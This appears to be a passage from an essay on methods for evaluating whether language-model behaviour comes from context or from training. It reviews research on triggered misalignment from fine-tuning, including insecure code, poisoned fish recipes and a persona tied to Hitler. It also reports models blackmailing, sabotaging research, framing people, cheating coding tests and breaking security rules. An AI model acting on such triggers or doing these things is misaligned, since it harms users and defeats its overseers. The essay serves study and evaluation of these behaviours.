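If the model mentions known drawbacks by default, a rule to answer only the question opposes that default, and a rule to mention known drawbacks agrees with it. A neutral rule covers a choice where the model has no preference, such as whether to offer delivery on Tuesday or Thursday. The evaluator assigns rules to shops at random and invents new shop names for each conversation, so the model can't infer a shop's rule from its name. The product notes appear next to the customer's question, so the model has to look back only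 for the rule.

The test requires a model that follows the opposing rules when there are only a few of them. GPT-5.5 never lied in KnownLieBench, even under a direct order, so it would probably ignore a rule that demanded lies, and the test could not show load weakening that rule's influence. Many models would probably follow a rule to leave out a drawback that nobody asked about. But a test using that rule measures how strongly a model favors candor, which may not predict whether it would tell an outright lie.

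Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, lists further requirements for using the number of rules as a measure of load. Each rule should have a clear pass or fail that a program can check, all rules should be about equally hard, and following one should not make another harder to follow. Many tests break the last requirement because all their rules apply to the same text. In one experiment that Kutomanov cites, two models kept lines of code to 79 characters in 97% and 99% of cases when that was the only rule, but in 2% and 20% when five other style rules applied. The extra rules may have overloaded the models or just made the code harder to write. Asking about one shop at a time avoids this problem because only one rule applies to each answer.

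The choice of checker can matter as much as the load. Kutomanov also cites a test with ten instructions per prompt, where a judge model scored 65.7% of answers as following all ten and a program scored 21.3%. In the kettle test, the model could choose between two prepared replies, and a program can score that choice without error.

When a rule is vague, a model that misunderstands it can appear to be only weakly influenced by it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents that seemed to abandon a goal partly because the system prompt didn't make clear that they had to spend their whole budget, including stocks they already held. When the prompt stated this explicitly, GPT-5-Mini followed the goal consistently. An evaluator should therefore confirm that the model follows each rule when that rule is the only one in the context.

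### Raising the load

The evaluator might test 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 shops. Since extra rules also lengthen the prompt, Ravulapalli and Chadha recommend holding the total length and the position of the relevant item constant. If each rule takes 25 tokens, a prompt with two rules needs 350 tokens of filler to match one with 16. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that how a small Gemma model retrieved paired items depended mainly on the number of items and much less on the length of the text.

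Filler can change behavior too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added unrelated, emotionally charged pictures and stories to moral questions, and some models' judgments shifted by 30% or more. Shop addresses and opening hours should be safer filler, but the evaluator should still measure the default with the same filler in place, by asking about a shop that has no rule.

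To vary the delay, the evaluator puts text between the rules and the customer's question. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave each of eight small models eight pairs to remember and found that 256 tokens of unrelated text lowered median recall from 54% to 20%. But the text also lowered recall of a single pair, by a median of about 14 percentage points across 12 models. In the median model, the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway from this lower starting point to chance hardly changed. The delay may therefore have made any pair harder to recall without making the models worse at keeping several apart. Testing with a single shop at every delay would separate these effects.

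For the second task, the evaluator can ask the model to solve arithmetic problems before it replies to the customer. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, inserted sums between the words of a sentence and asked models to solve them before answering a question about the sentence. In a control condition, the models saw the sums but had to ignore them. The control was important because four of the seven models generally did no worse when they solved the sums than when they ignored them, so the inserted text affected those models more than the extra work did.

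Making the second task longer doesn't always increase the load. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) combined formatting instructions with arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the instructions in 78.5% of cases with one problem, 84.4% with three and 72.2% with five. A model can also keep up its performance on one task by doing worse on the other, so the evaluator should score both. Emura and Sugawara excluded trials where the model got the sums wrong. This ensures that the model did the extra work, but it may also remove the trials where the load was heaviest.

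The order of the rules also matters. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested seven models on lists of rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. All seven were less likely to apply a rule correctly the later it appeared in the list. In other experiments that Kutomanov reviews, some models did better with later items. Rules of each type should therefore appear equally often at every position. Otherwise, opposing rules could fail more often only because of their position.

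Six set sizes, two delays, three versions of the second task (absent, ignored and solved) and three types of rule make 108 combinations. At 100 conversations each, the test takes 10,800 conversations. Asking several questions in each conversation would reduce that number, but the answers would not be independent.

### Calculating the weight of context

A simple model of the results assumes that in each answer, the language model either follows the shop's rule or behaves as it would by default. Let w, the weight of context, be the probability that it follows the rule, and d the rate at which it gives the demanded answer by default. It then gives the demanded answer with probability:

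p = w + (1 − w)d

The second term covers cases where the default happens to match the rule. Solving for w gives:

w = (p − d)/(1 − d)

The hypothetical model volunteers drawbacks 90% of the time, so d is 0.10 for opposing rules. Suppose it gives the answer the opposing rule requires in 91% of cases with two shops and 46% with 16. Then w is 0.81/0.90 = 0.90 with two shops and 0.36/0.90 = 0.40 with 16.

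If the model returns to its default whenever it doesn't follow a rule, these weights also predict its scores on the other rules. With 16 shops, it should give the answer an agreeing rule requires with probability 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.94. For neutral rules with two possible answers, the probability is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70. Going from two shops to 16 should therefore lower its score by 45 percentage points on opposing rules but only 5 on agreeing ones.

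If the score for agreeing rules also falls to 0.70, the load has made the model's answers worse in general. The table compares the two outcomes.

| Type of rule | Default rate of the demanded answer | Two shops | 16 shops, return to default | 16 shops, general damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Agreeing | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

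The score for opposing rules is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who tested only those rules couldn't tell the outcomes apart. Psychologists use a similar comparison, called process dissociation, to estimate how much each of two mental processes contributes to a judgment. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* applies this method to moral dilemmas. It explains that the method compares situations where both processes favor the same response with situations where they favor different ones.

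In the kettle test, this gives an estimate of w without a separate measurement of the default. The default rates for opposing and agreeing rules add up to 1, so w equals the sum of the two scores minus 1. If the model returns to its default, w is 0.46 + 0.94 − 1 = 0.40, which matches the earlier calculation. If the damage is general, w is 0.46 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.16. When it doesn't follow a rule, the model would then volunteer drawbacks (1 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.16) = 64% of the time, well below its usual 90%. In that case, the original estimate of 0.40 was too high because it assumed that load had left the default unchanged.

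This calculation assumes that opposing and agreeing rules carry the same weight. Their weights may differ, because a model could ignore an opposing rule as objectionable. Neutral rules provide a check, since their score should be 0.5 + w/2.

The estimates need a fair amount of data. With 100 answers for p and another 100 for d, the 95% margin of error on a w of 0.40 is about ±0.12 for opposing rules. For agreeing rules, it is nearly ±0.6, because the default already produces most of the demanded answers. Agreeing rules therefore can't measure w on their own, but they can show whether load has caused general damage.

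To test what causes a behavior, the evaluator can put the suspected cause among the rules. In the refund test, for example, a model may be honest only because the prompt contains a formal policy. If it would be honest half the time without the policy, the weights above imply that its honesty will fall from 95% with two shops to 70% with 16. If it would be honest 95% of the time without the policy, its honesty should stay at 95% or higher under load. Deleting the policy is a simpler test, and a better one when the evaluator already knows which text to delete. Varying the load is more useful for predicting what a model will do when its instructions have lost some of their influence, as may happen late in a long task.

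### Errors that are not returns to the default

A model that fails to use the right rule may use another shop's rule instead of its default. Most of the wrong answers in Wang and Sun's experiments came from elsewhere in the context, and Kutomanov's task produced similar errors. Dipankar Sarkar analyzed GPT-4o mini answers that kept the original text's line structure. When the model changed a word that no rule covered, it used the replacement word from one of the rules 95% of the time.

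Such mix-ups can look like general damage. Suppose the model finds the right rule 40% of the time and otherwise picks another shop's rule about drawbacks at random. If half of those rules require candor, it will score about 0.70 on both opposing and agreeing rules. To detect mix-ups, the evaluator can keep one shop's rule fixed and change the others. If the answers for that shop change, the model is either applying other shops' rules or treating them as evidence of what the business wants in general. Neutral rules with many possible answers can distinguish these explanations, because the evaluator can then trace each wrong answer to a particular shop.

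The weight of context also combines two things: whether the model can recall a rule and whether it acts on it. Ravulapalli and Chadha suggest scoring these separately. In the kettle test, the evaluator can ask for the shop's rule in one set of conversations and put the customer's question in another. If r is the probability of recalling the rule and c the probability of obeying a rule that the model recalls, then:

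p = rc + (1 − r)d

Suppose the model can state the correct rule 80% of the time with 16 shops. Since p is 0.46 and d is 0.10, c must be (0.46 − 0.02)/0.80 = 0.55. Forgetting alone can't explain the low score, because the model obeys only 55% of the opposing rules it can recall, compared with about 91% when there are two shops and it recalls both rules. This calculation assumes that the model can also recall a rule when answering a customer if it can state that rule on request. Stating the rule on request may be easier, in which case this estimate of c is too low.

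### Checking retention in a fresh context

After the main test, the evaluator asks the same questions in new conversations without any rules, as a counterpart to the surprise test in people. The model should return to its default. If it still follows a shop's rule, the rule must have reached it some other way, perhaps through a memory feature or a file of notes from an earlier conversation.

The fresh context also provides an independent check on the calculation. Bera and colleagues argue that a method for separating working memory from slow learning should predict choices in a later test that it was not fitted to. In the kettle test, the scores of 0.46 and 0.94 under load imply that the model volunteers drawbacks 90% of the time when it doesn't follow a rule. If it also does so 90% of the time in a fresh context, the calculation has predicted the rate correctly. Scores of 0.46 and 0.70 would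 instead imply a rate of 64%. A rate of 90% in the fresh context would then show that the load had changed something besides the influence of the rules.

The evaluator also needs a behavior known to come from training. To create one, the evaluator can fine-tune a copy of the model on the rules for a few fixed shops and leave those rules out of the prompt, stopping once the copy follows them about as often as it follows rules in a short prompt. The copy should keep following the trained rules in a fresh context and under load, but follow rules given only in the prompt less often.

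### Results from partial versions of the test

Emura and Sugawara's experiment is the clearest evidence that load can push a model toward what it learned in training. Some of their sentences were implausible, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender." When asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail, a model had to follow the grammar and answer no, although yes was more plausible from general knowledge. The implausible sentences resemble opposing rules, and the plausible sentences resemble agreeing rules.

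In four of the six grammatical constructions tested, GPT-4o's accuracy on implausible sentences fell more when it solved sums than when it ignored the sums. Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, showed a similar pattern, but both stayed close to 100% accuracy. Among the 14 people whose data the researchers kept, the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 6.4 percentage points when they solved the sums and 3.5 when they ignored them. These results concern knowledge about bartenders and cocktails, and a preference for honesty may respond differently.

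*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a test of values. Coding agents did a series of 12 tasks under one standing rule that favored one value over another. For example, a rule might require the agent to put passwords directly into the code for convenience, or forbid this for security. In some versions, comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke rules that opposed security or privacy more often than rules that supported them. When comments urged GPT-5 mini to put security ahead of a rule about efficiency, its violation rate rose from zero to 100% by the ninth task.

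The kettle test predicts this difference between opposing and agreeing rules. However, there was only ever one rule, and arguments against it built up as the context grew, so the agents may have been responding to the arguments rather than losing track of the rule. Without hostile comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 still broke the convenience rule more often as the tasks went on, but a judge model that looked for deliberate violations didn't confirm these results, so the violations may have been mistakes. Grok also broke the privacy rule when comments argued for more useful data, so load and pressure don't always push an agent toward the safer value.

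Experiments with formatting rules give conflicting results. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight rules at the start of a long technical conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of cases at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Models use bullet points by default in such reports, so the ban resembles an opposing rule. But Mittal found that bans on commas and on particular words were among the instructions least affected by a second task, while instructions about how to end an answer often failed.

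The formula for p explains part of this conflict. A ban on a word that the model rarely uses has a default rate near 1, so its score can barely fall, whereas the score for a ban on commas, which models use constantly, can fall much further. Mittal tested each type of instruction with only six prompts, all single requests, while Gamage's conversations lasted up to 25 turns. Evaluators should measure the default rate for each rule rather than assume that prohibitions as a group are fragile or robust.

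Gamage's experiment also shows that the subject of the filler matters. Descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools made two other models break more rules. Replacing them with descriptions at least as long but on a different subject removed 62% to 100% of the effect. An evaluator who used only one kind of filler might mistake the effect of its subject for an effect of load.

There is also a little evidence on whether preferences persist when models have less context to draw on. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) limited how much of a 188-trial experiment models could see, in some cases to just 12 trials. Most models became less accurate at reaching their chosen goals, but the goals they chose hardly changed. This fits the prediction that trained behavior does not change when context is limited. However, the goals were part of an alchemy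 game, and hiding earlier trials only crudely imitates limited memory.

### Strong models and written reasoning

The test fails if the model can follow every rule at every load, because the score for opposing rules then stays near 100% and the evaluator learns only that the load was too light. Kutomanov's seven models, all small or inexpensive, fell to 50% correct replacements at between 10 and 36 rules. On an easier task, the best 2025 model in one study that Kutomanov cites included 68% of 500 required words in a business report. A test that stops at 32 shops may therefore be too easy for current frontier models, so the evaluator should keep adding shops until w falls clearly below 1, or report the largest number at which it didn't.

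Steps between set sizes shouldn't be too large. In one version of their experiment, Wang and Sun presented all the updates to one category before moving on to the next. Accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain amount of interference, then fell to nearly zero. An evaluator who tested only 16 and 256 shops could miss the range where the rules weaken but the model still gives sensible answers.

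Written reasoning can also cancel the effect of load. A model that reasons before it answers can find the shop's rule and restate it right before the reply. Even in 2023, step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-3.5's performance on the spatial memory task used by Gong and colleagues. Mittal's results suggest how much restating a rule might help. Five arithmetic problems lowered compliance with formatting instructions by 17 to 20 percentage points, but compliance was 93% to 100% when the prompt highlighted the instruction and ended with a reminder. Those prompts also omitted the original writing task, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reminder.

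Turning reasoning off, the obvious remedy, can change the values under test. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas where honesty had a downside. The models favored honesty in about 80% of cases when they had to answer at once. They were more likely to choose it after reasoning, and generally more so the longer they reasoned. An evaluator should therefore run the test with and without reasoning and measure a separate default for each. It also helps to record how often the model restates the right rule when reasoning is on. If it does so nearly every time, the test has not put the rule under load.

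### Values that need thought and habits that don't

The results from Yuan and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. If a model's honesty depends partly on thinking a case through, a demanding second task could weaken it even if that honesty was trained. Suppose a model is honest 90% of the time after reasoning and 80% when it has to answer at once. A second task that uses up its reasoning could lower its honesty by 10 percentage points, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the honesty depended on the context. The control is to measure honesty under the same second task with no rules in the prompt. If honesty falls there too, the load has affected the trained value.

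The human evidence doesn't settle which values load should affect. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reviews studies in which people who had to remember dots or digits became less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. One of these studies used process dissociation and traced the change to weaker concern for the overall outcome. The effect is disputed, and *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticizes the theory behind it, that such sacrifices require controlled thought. Deliberation may even affect honesty in opposite ways in people and models. Yuan and colleagues cite research in which people tended to become less honest when given time to deliberate, whereas the models became more honest.

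Load can also favor honesty for reasons unrelated to the strength of the rules. Yuan and colleagues found that rewording a dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding noise to a model's activations reversed deceptive choices much more often than honest ones. A crowded prompt is another kind of disturbance, so a model might return to honesty under load because its deceptive answers were unstable, even if it could still state the rule that required them. A high score for stating the rule when asked and a low score for following it would support this explanation.

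A behavior that persists under load may be a habit rather than a value, as Collins concluded about people's slow learning. A language model might mention that a kettle's handle gets hot only because kettle reviews in its training data often did, and not because it generally tends to tell customers what they would want to know. Either the habit or the general tendency would keep the candor score high under load.

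To separate habit from value, the evaluator needs cases where the two lead to different answers, such as kettles whose notes say that the maker has fixed the handle. Suppose that with two shops, the model warns about the handle for 90% of the faulty kettles and 2% of the repaired ones, so it can clearly read the notes. With 32 shops, it still warns about 90% of the faulty kettles but also about 60% of the repaired ones. These false warnings, which a test with only faulty kettles would miss, show that much of the model's apparent candor under load is a habit of mentioning hot handles.

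## Telling a trained response to a cue from an inference made on the spot

Removing context, or weakening it with load, can reveal a disposition that appears in nearly any setting. But it can hide a conditional disposition, because it also removes the cue. For example, a model that misbehaves only when its answer has to look like code will seem well behaved in an empty conversation.

If adding the cue produces the bad behavior, the evaluator still doesn't know why. Training may have tied the behavior to the cue, or the model may have taken the cue as evidence of what the user wanted.

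### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues looked for hidden cues in models that did well on standard questions. They mixed examples of unrequested insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the results, usually training three copies per mixture. They asked each copy eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They tested the models without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, which resembled the format of the insecure code.

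| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers: no system prompt | Misaligned answers: coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The coding prompt brought out the full range of emergent misalignment, with harmful advice, extreme views and deception on topics unrelated to programming. For GPT-4o, a mixture with 20% insecure code had nearly as much effect as one with 90%, and even 5% produced some misalignment when the cue was present. On some questions, the misalignment rate peaked at an intermediate mixture, so a test with only one or two questions could rank the models wrongly.

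Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can fit harmful examples in two ways. It can make the model harmful in general, or it can tie the harmful behavior to features of the harmful examples, such as their format. Including benign conversations in the training set discourages the first solution, because a generally harmful model would predict them badly, but it does little to prevent the second. The model may not need benign examples to tie harmful behavior to a cue, since *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* concludes that triggers can confine misalignment in models trained only on harmful examples.

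The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They trained models on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. With 20%, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Adding "in the maritime industry" to a question about how to make a quick buck raised the rate from zero to 4.3%. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which also misbehaved on some questions unrelated to the sea.

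Further training on good examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 benign conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared without the coding prompt, but the rate with it was 0.41%, about ten times higher. This is much weaker evidence than the results for mixed data, because it rests on about 10 answers out of 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions. However, the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and similar patterns appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

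A later study, *ContextLift* (2026), also found that diluted training data left misalignment at about 2% without a cue and between 11.5% and 22.0% with a cue from the training topic. Adding 20% general safety data still left misalignment with the cue between 7.5% and 18.3%. Safety examples worked better when a sentence describing a situation came before the request. Including such a sentence mattered more than which situation it described, which suggests that general safety data fails partly because it contains so little context.

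### Four controls

To find out why a cue changes a model's behavior, the evaluator should first give the same cue to a control model. An experiment on inoculation prompting shows how informative this can be. In inoculation prompting, developers add a system prompt to training examples of bad behavior to make that behavior seem expected, so that training on them is less likely to change the model's general character. They leave the prompt out after training. According to *Conditional misalignment*, Anthropic has used this method to train its production models.

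Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. They added an inoculation prompt to the training data, the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that prompt at test time, nine of the ten fine-tuned copies largely stopped giving their name as Hitler when a question used the distinctive format. With the prompt restored, those nine called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Models trained on the same facts without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time with no system prompt and never with the prompt present. Because the same sentence triggered the persona in one group of models and suppressed it in the other, its meaning alone can't explain its effect.

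A difference from the control model shows that training mattered, but not what the model learned. Training might have made the model more likely to draw a particular inference, rather than tying the behavior to specific wording. The second control therefore keeps the form of the cue but reverses its meaning. In the same nine copies, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the Hitler persona at substantial rates, as did prompts that shared only a few words with the original. A model that inferred its role from the prompt's meaning should have remained an ordinary assistant.

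But the results varied widely between copies. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed to be Hitler, while others did up to 90% of the time. A prohibition can also make the forbidden behavior more likely by mentioning it, so the evaluator should give the reversed cue to the control model too.

The third control rewords the cue but keeps its meaning. In another version of the experiment, the inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have. With this prompt, the model answered "Hitler" 90% of the time when asked its name. Some paraphrases in quite different words also had a substantial effect, but deleting just "well-known" or "20th-century" from the prompt removed the effect. These models had apparently tied the persona to something closer to the prompt's meaning than to its wording.

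This result limits what the second and third controls can show, because a trained response to a meaning can survive a change of wording, just as an inference would. Comparison with the control model can still distinguish the two in this case, because the prompt never mentions Hitler and an ordinary model has no special reason to choose him over other famous people.

The fourth control is a prompted copy, a control model with a prompt that makes it misbehave about as often as the tested model does with the cue. For the coding cue, the evaluator might use the prompt "Users of this service enjoy shocking answers." The evaluator then gives both models the same counter-evidence, such as a message that users now want careful answers. If the tested model was also inferring what users wanted, the message should change its behavior about as much as it changes the copy's. If the tested model's behavior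 instead comes from a trained link to the Python format, the message may have less effect than removing the format.

| Comparison | General disposition | Conditional disposition | In-context adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model, no cue | Behavior present | Behavior absent | Behavior absent |
| Tested model, cue present | Little change | Behavior appears | Behavior appears |
| Control model, same cue | Behavior absent | Behavior absent | Behavior appears |
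| Same form, opposite meaning | Little change | Behavior appears if training tied it to the form | Behavior absent or reversed |
| Same meaning, new form | Little change | Behavior appears if training tied it to the meaning | Behavior appears |
| Counter-evidence, compared with a prompted copy | Changes less than the copy | Depends more on the cue than on the counter-evidence | Changes about as much as the copy |

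The evaluator also has to check the rest of the context. Berczi and colleagues' tagged personas came from the prompt alone, because examples in the same prompt linked the tags to the persona. If nothing in the context links an arbitrary cue to the response, the link must already be in the weights.

Finally, the test should change the prompt equally for both models. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examines seven experimental setups and warns that researchers can misread results when they don't control for differences between training and test prompts. Leaving out an inoculation prompt during testing removes a cue that only the inoculated model was trained with, so some of the apparent benefit of inoculation may come from the missing cue.

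### A difference of differences

To measure how much of a cue's effect comes from training, the evaluator can subtract its effect on the control model from its effect on the tested model:

effect of training on the response to the cue = (tested model with cue − tested model without cue) − (control model with cue − control model without cue)

For GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code, the coding prompt raised the misalignment rate from below 0.4% to 22.3%, an increase of at least 21.9 percentage points. The original GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned on insecure code, gave no misaligned answers with the coding prompt. The prompt therefore can't have raised its rate, so the difference between the two models' changes is also at least 21.9 points. Almost none of the effect came from an inference that GPT-4o would have drawn without the insecure-code training.

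The original model is a convenient but imperfect control, because it had none of the fine-tuning, rather than lacking only the insecure code. A better control gets the same amount of training on harmless versions of the same examples. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Its misalignment rate was near zero on the standard questions but 7.1% when the question mentioned a class and legitimate purposes. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. This control is also imperfect, because its training data contained no requests about teaching. Training a model on secure code requested for a class would test whether the insecure code was essential.

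Percentage points can mislead if the cue also affects the control model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky advice under system prompts that contained an invented word for a quarantine. The test prompts didn't contain that word. On questions unlike the training data, the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate was 17% with an ordinary prompt and 37% with a prompt that described the model as "in quarantine mode". Before this fine-tuning, the rate was 2% with either prompt. The cue's effect was therefore 20 percentage points larger after fine-tuning, or 1.05 larger in log odds.

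If the quarantine prompt had instead raised the rate from 2% to 5% before fine-tuning, the cue would have had almost the same influence on both models, raising the log odds by 0.95 before fine-tuning and 1.05 after it. Fine-tuning would mainly have raised the default rate. The difference of differences would still be 17 points, though, which could be mistaken for a large trained response to the cue. The evaluator should therefore report the results in both percentage points and log odds when the control model's rate is above zero.

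The number of training runs matters as well as the number of answers. The copies with the inoculated Hitler persona ranged from 0% to 90% on a single prompt, and sampling thousands of answers from one copy would not have revealed that range. Each fine-tuned copy is better treated as one observation, so three copies are a small sample.

### The same belief from training and from a prompt

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared trained models with prompted ones on a large scale. They chose six beliefs about oneself from the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, they fine-tuned copies of ten open-weight models on about 343 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions fitted the belief but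 hardly ever named it.

The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. The reply to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its choice. The main analysis covered five kinds of question that training had not included, such as how the speaker would cope or why an event had happened. Before training, a model chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Training raised the figure for the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points.

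Prompts had a similar effect. The researchers prompted the original models with each belief, written as a one-sentence statement, a longer persona description, or that description plus 8 to 32 of the training examples. With the most effective prompt for each model, the models chose the matching belief 6.7 to 21.4 points more often.

Trained and prompted models also behaved similarly on other tasks. Models trained to see themselves as incapable answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to see themselves as capable, on questions that both could answer correctly. Prompts reproduced this and other effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. An evaluator who saw only the questionnaire scores and these behaviors would have had little basis for telling trained beliefs from prompted ones.

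Wu and colleagues did find a difference when they estimated how strongly each belief influenced the choice of replies after accounting for how closely a reply resembled the training text. A trained belief still had an influence of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). The same adjustment cut the influence of a belief supplied by a persona description in the prompt from 0.28 to 0.02. This suggests that the prompted models mostly favored replies that resembled the training text, while training had a wider effect. The analysis was exploratory, however, and the persona descriptions named some of the patterns that the questionnaire measured, so the two kinds of model didn't get equivalent information.

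Changing the setting is a simpler test. All the training used a system prompt about an ordinary person talking with a counselor. When the researchers removed that prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the trained models kept 44% to 88% of the original shift, whereas a belief that comes only from a prompt disappears when the prompt is removed. The shift did shrink, so the training seems to have produced both a general tendency and one that depends on the counseling setting.

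The study also illustrates why a control model needs some training too. For three of the models, the researchers trained other copies on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events. These copies chose the replies for "worthy" 14 to 24 points more often than the original models did, despite having no training on that belief. Training on "worthy" itself added another 5 to 17 points. If the researchers had compared only against the original models, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the belief, when it came largely from fine-tuning on calm, everyday replies.

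Wu and colleagues didn't test how the models responded to contrary evidence. A useful next experiment would be to start with a trained belief and a prompted one of equal strength, then measure how each changes as the amount of contrary evidence increases.

### How far a trained behavior spreads

Training on the same examples can produce a general disposition or a conditional one, and the prompt used in training seems to affect which. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no special instructions, and that this persona influences its behavior in every other role. Fine-tuning with a prompt that evokes something close to the default persona changes that persona, so the new behavior spreads to other roles. If the prompt evokes a very different character, the behavior tends to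 stay with that character.

In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B refused all harmful requests until the researchers fine-tuned it to accept them without any system prompt. A system prompt telling the fine-tuned model to refuse then cut acceptance from 100% to 26%, but the original model accepted none under the same prompt. The original model's default of refusing also limited the effect of a malicious system prompt, which led it to accept only 76% of harmful requests.

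To test the wider theory, Zhao and colleagues trained two small models on four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each behavior under each of 15 system prompts, for 120 in all. For each copy, they measured narrowness, the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 30% elsewhere has a narrowness of 60 points.

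Before fine-tuning, the researchers had also measured how far each training prompt moved the model's activations from their default pattern. Behaviors learned under prompts that caused larger shifts stayed narrower. The average correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

The researchers then changed the distance deliberately. They trained a model to continue web text under a playful system prompt just as it would by default, and afterward taught it new behaviors under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 26 points to 6 for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 62 to 51 for goblins. This is better evidence than the correlations, although some preliminary training that barely changed the distance also reduced the narrowness of flattery, to 17 points. Distance is therefore probably one of several influences.

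If the theory is right, an evaluator needs more than the training examples to judge how far a behavior will spread. The evaluator also needs to know what prompt accompanied them and whether earlier training made that prompt more or less like the default. But the experiments varied only system prompts, so they don't explain why a topic such as fish would become a cue when good and bad recipes come in the same format.

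In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers about one subject, then measured how often the models gave such answers on that subject and on others. The two rates fell along a nearly straight line on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100% much as log odds do. For unsafe advice on medicine and home repairs, one line fitted all the models closely (R² = 0.97). Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Updating only the last three layers of the network gave a flatter line, with less spread beyond medicine for the same amount of unsafe medical advice once the model had learned it well.

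An evaluator who knows how often a model shows a behavior on its training topic could use such a line to estimate the rate on other topics. The line has to be fitted to other models trained in a similar way. Predictions for models left out of the fit were good for flattery (median R² = 0.94) but weaker for unsafe advice (0.67). The method may also fail for mixed training data. In *ContextLift*, models still gave bad advice in at least 93% of cases on their training topic, but in only 1% to 6% of cases on other topics without a cue. An estimate based only on the training-topic rate would have made them look much more dangerous on other topics than they were.

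### Training on cases like the test

Good behavior can depend on a cue too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model sabotaged the research significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that another name detached the model from the character its safety training had shaped. A different name might also have made the scenario seem more like fiction, which would be an inference from the context. Testing a version without the safety training on the same scenario, with the same names for the AI, would help distinguish these explanations.

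A model can also learn to behave well in situations that resemble a test. Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehavior by Claude Sonnet 4 in three tests where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as many of these transcripts lowered it to about 1%.

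None of this training on test-like scenarios reduced misbehavior in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of situations. The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations produced about the same test score as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on the audit.

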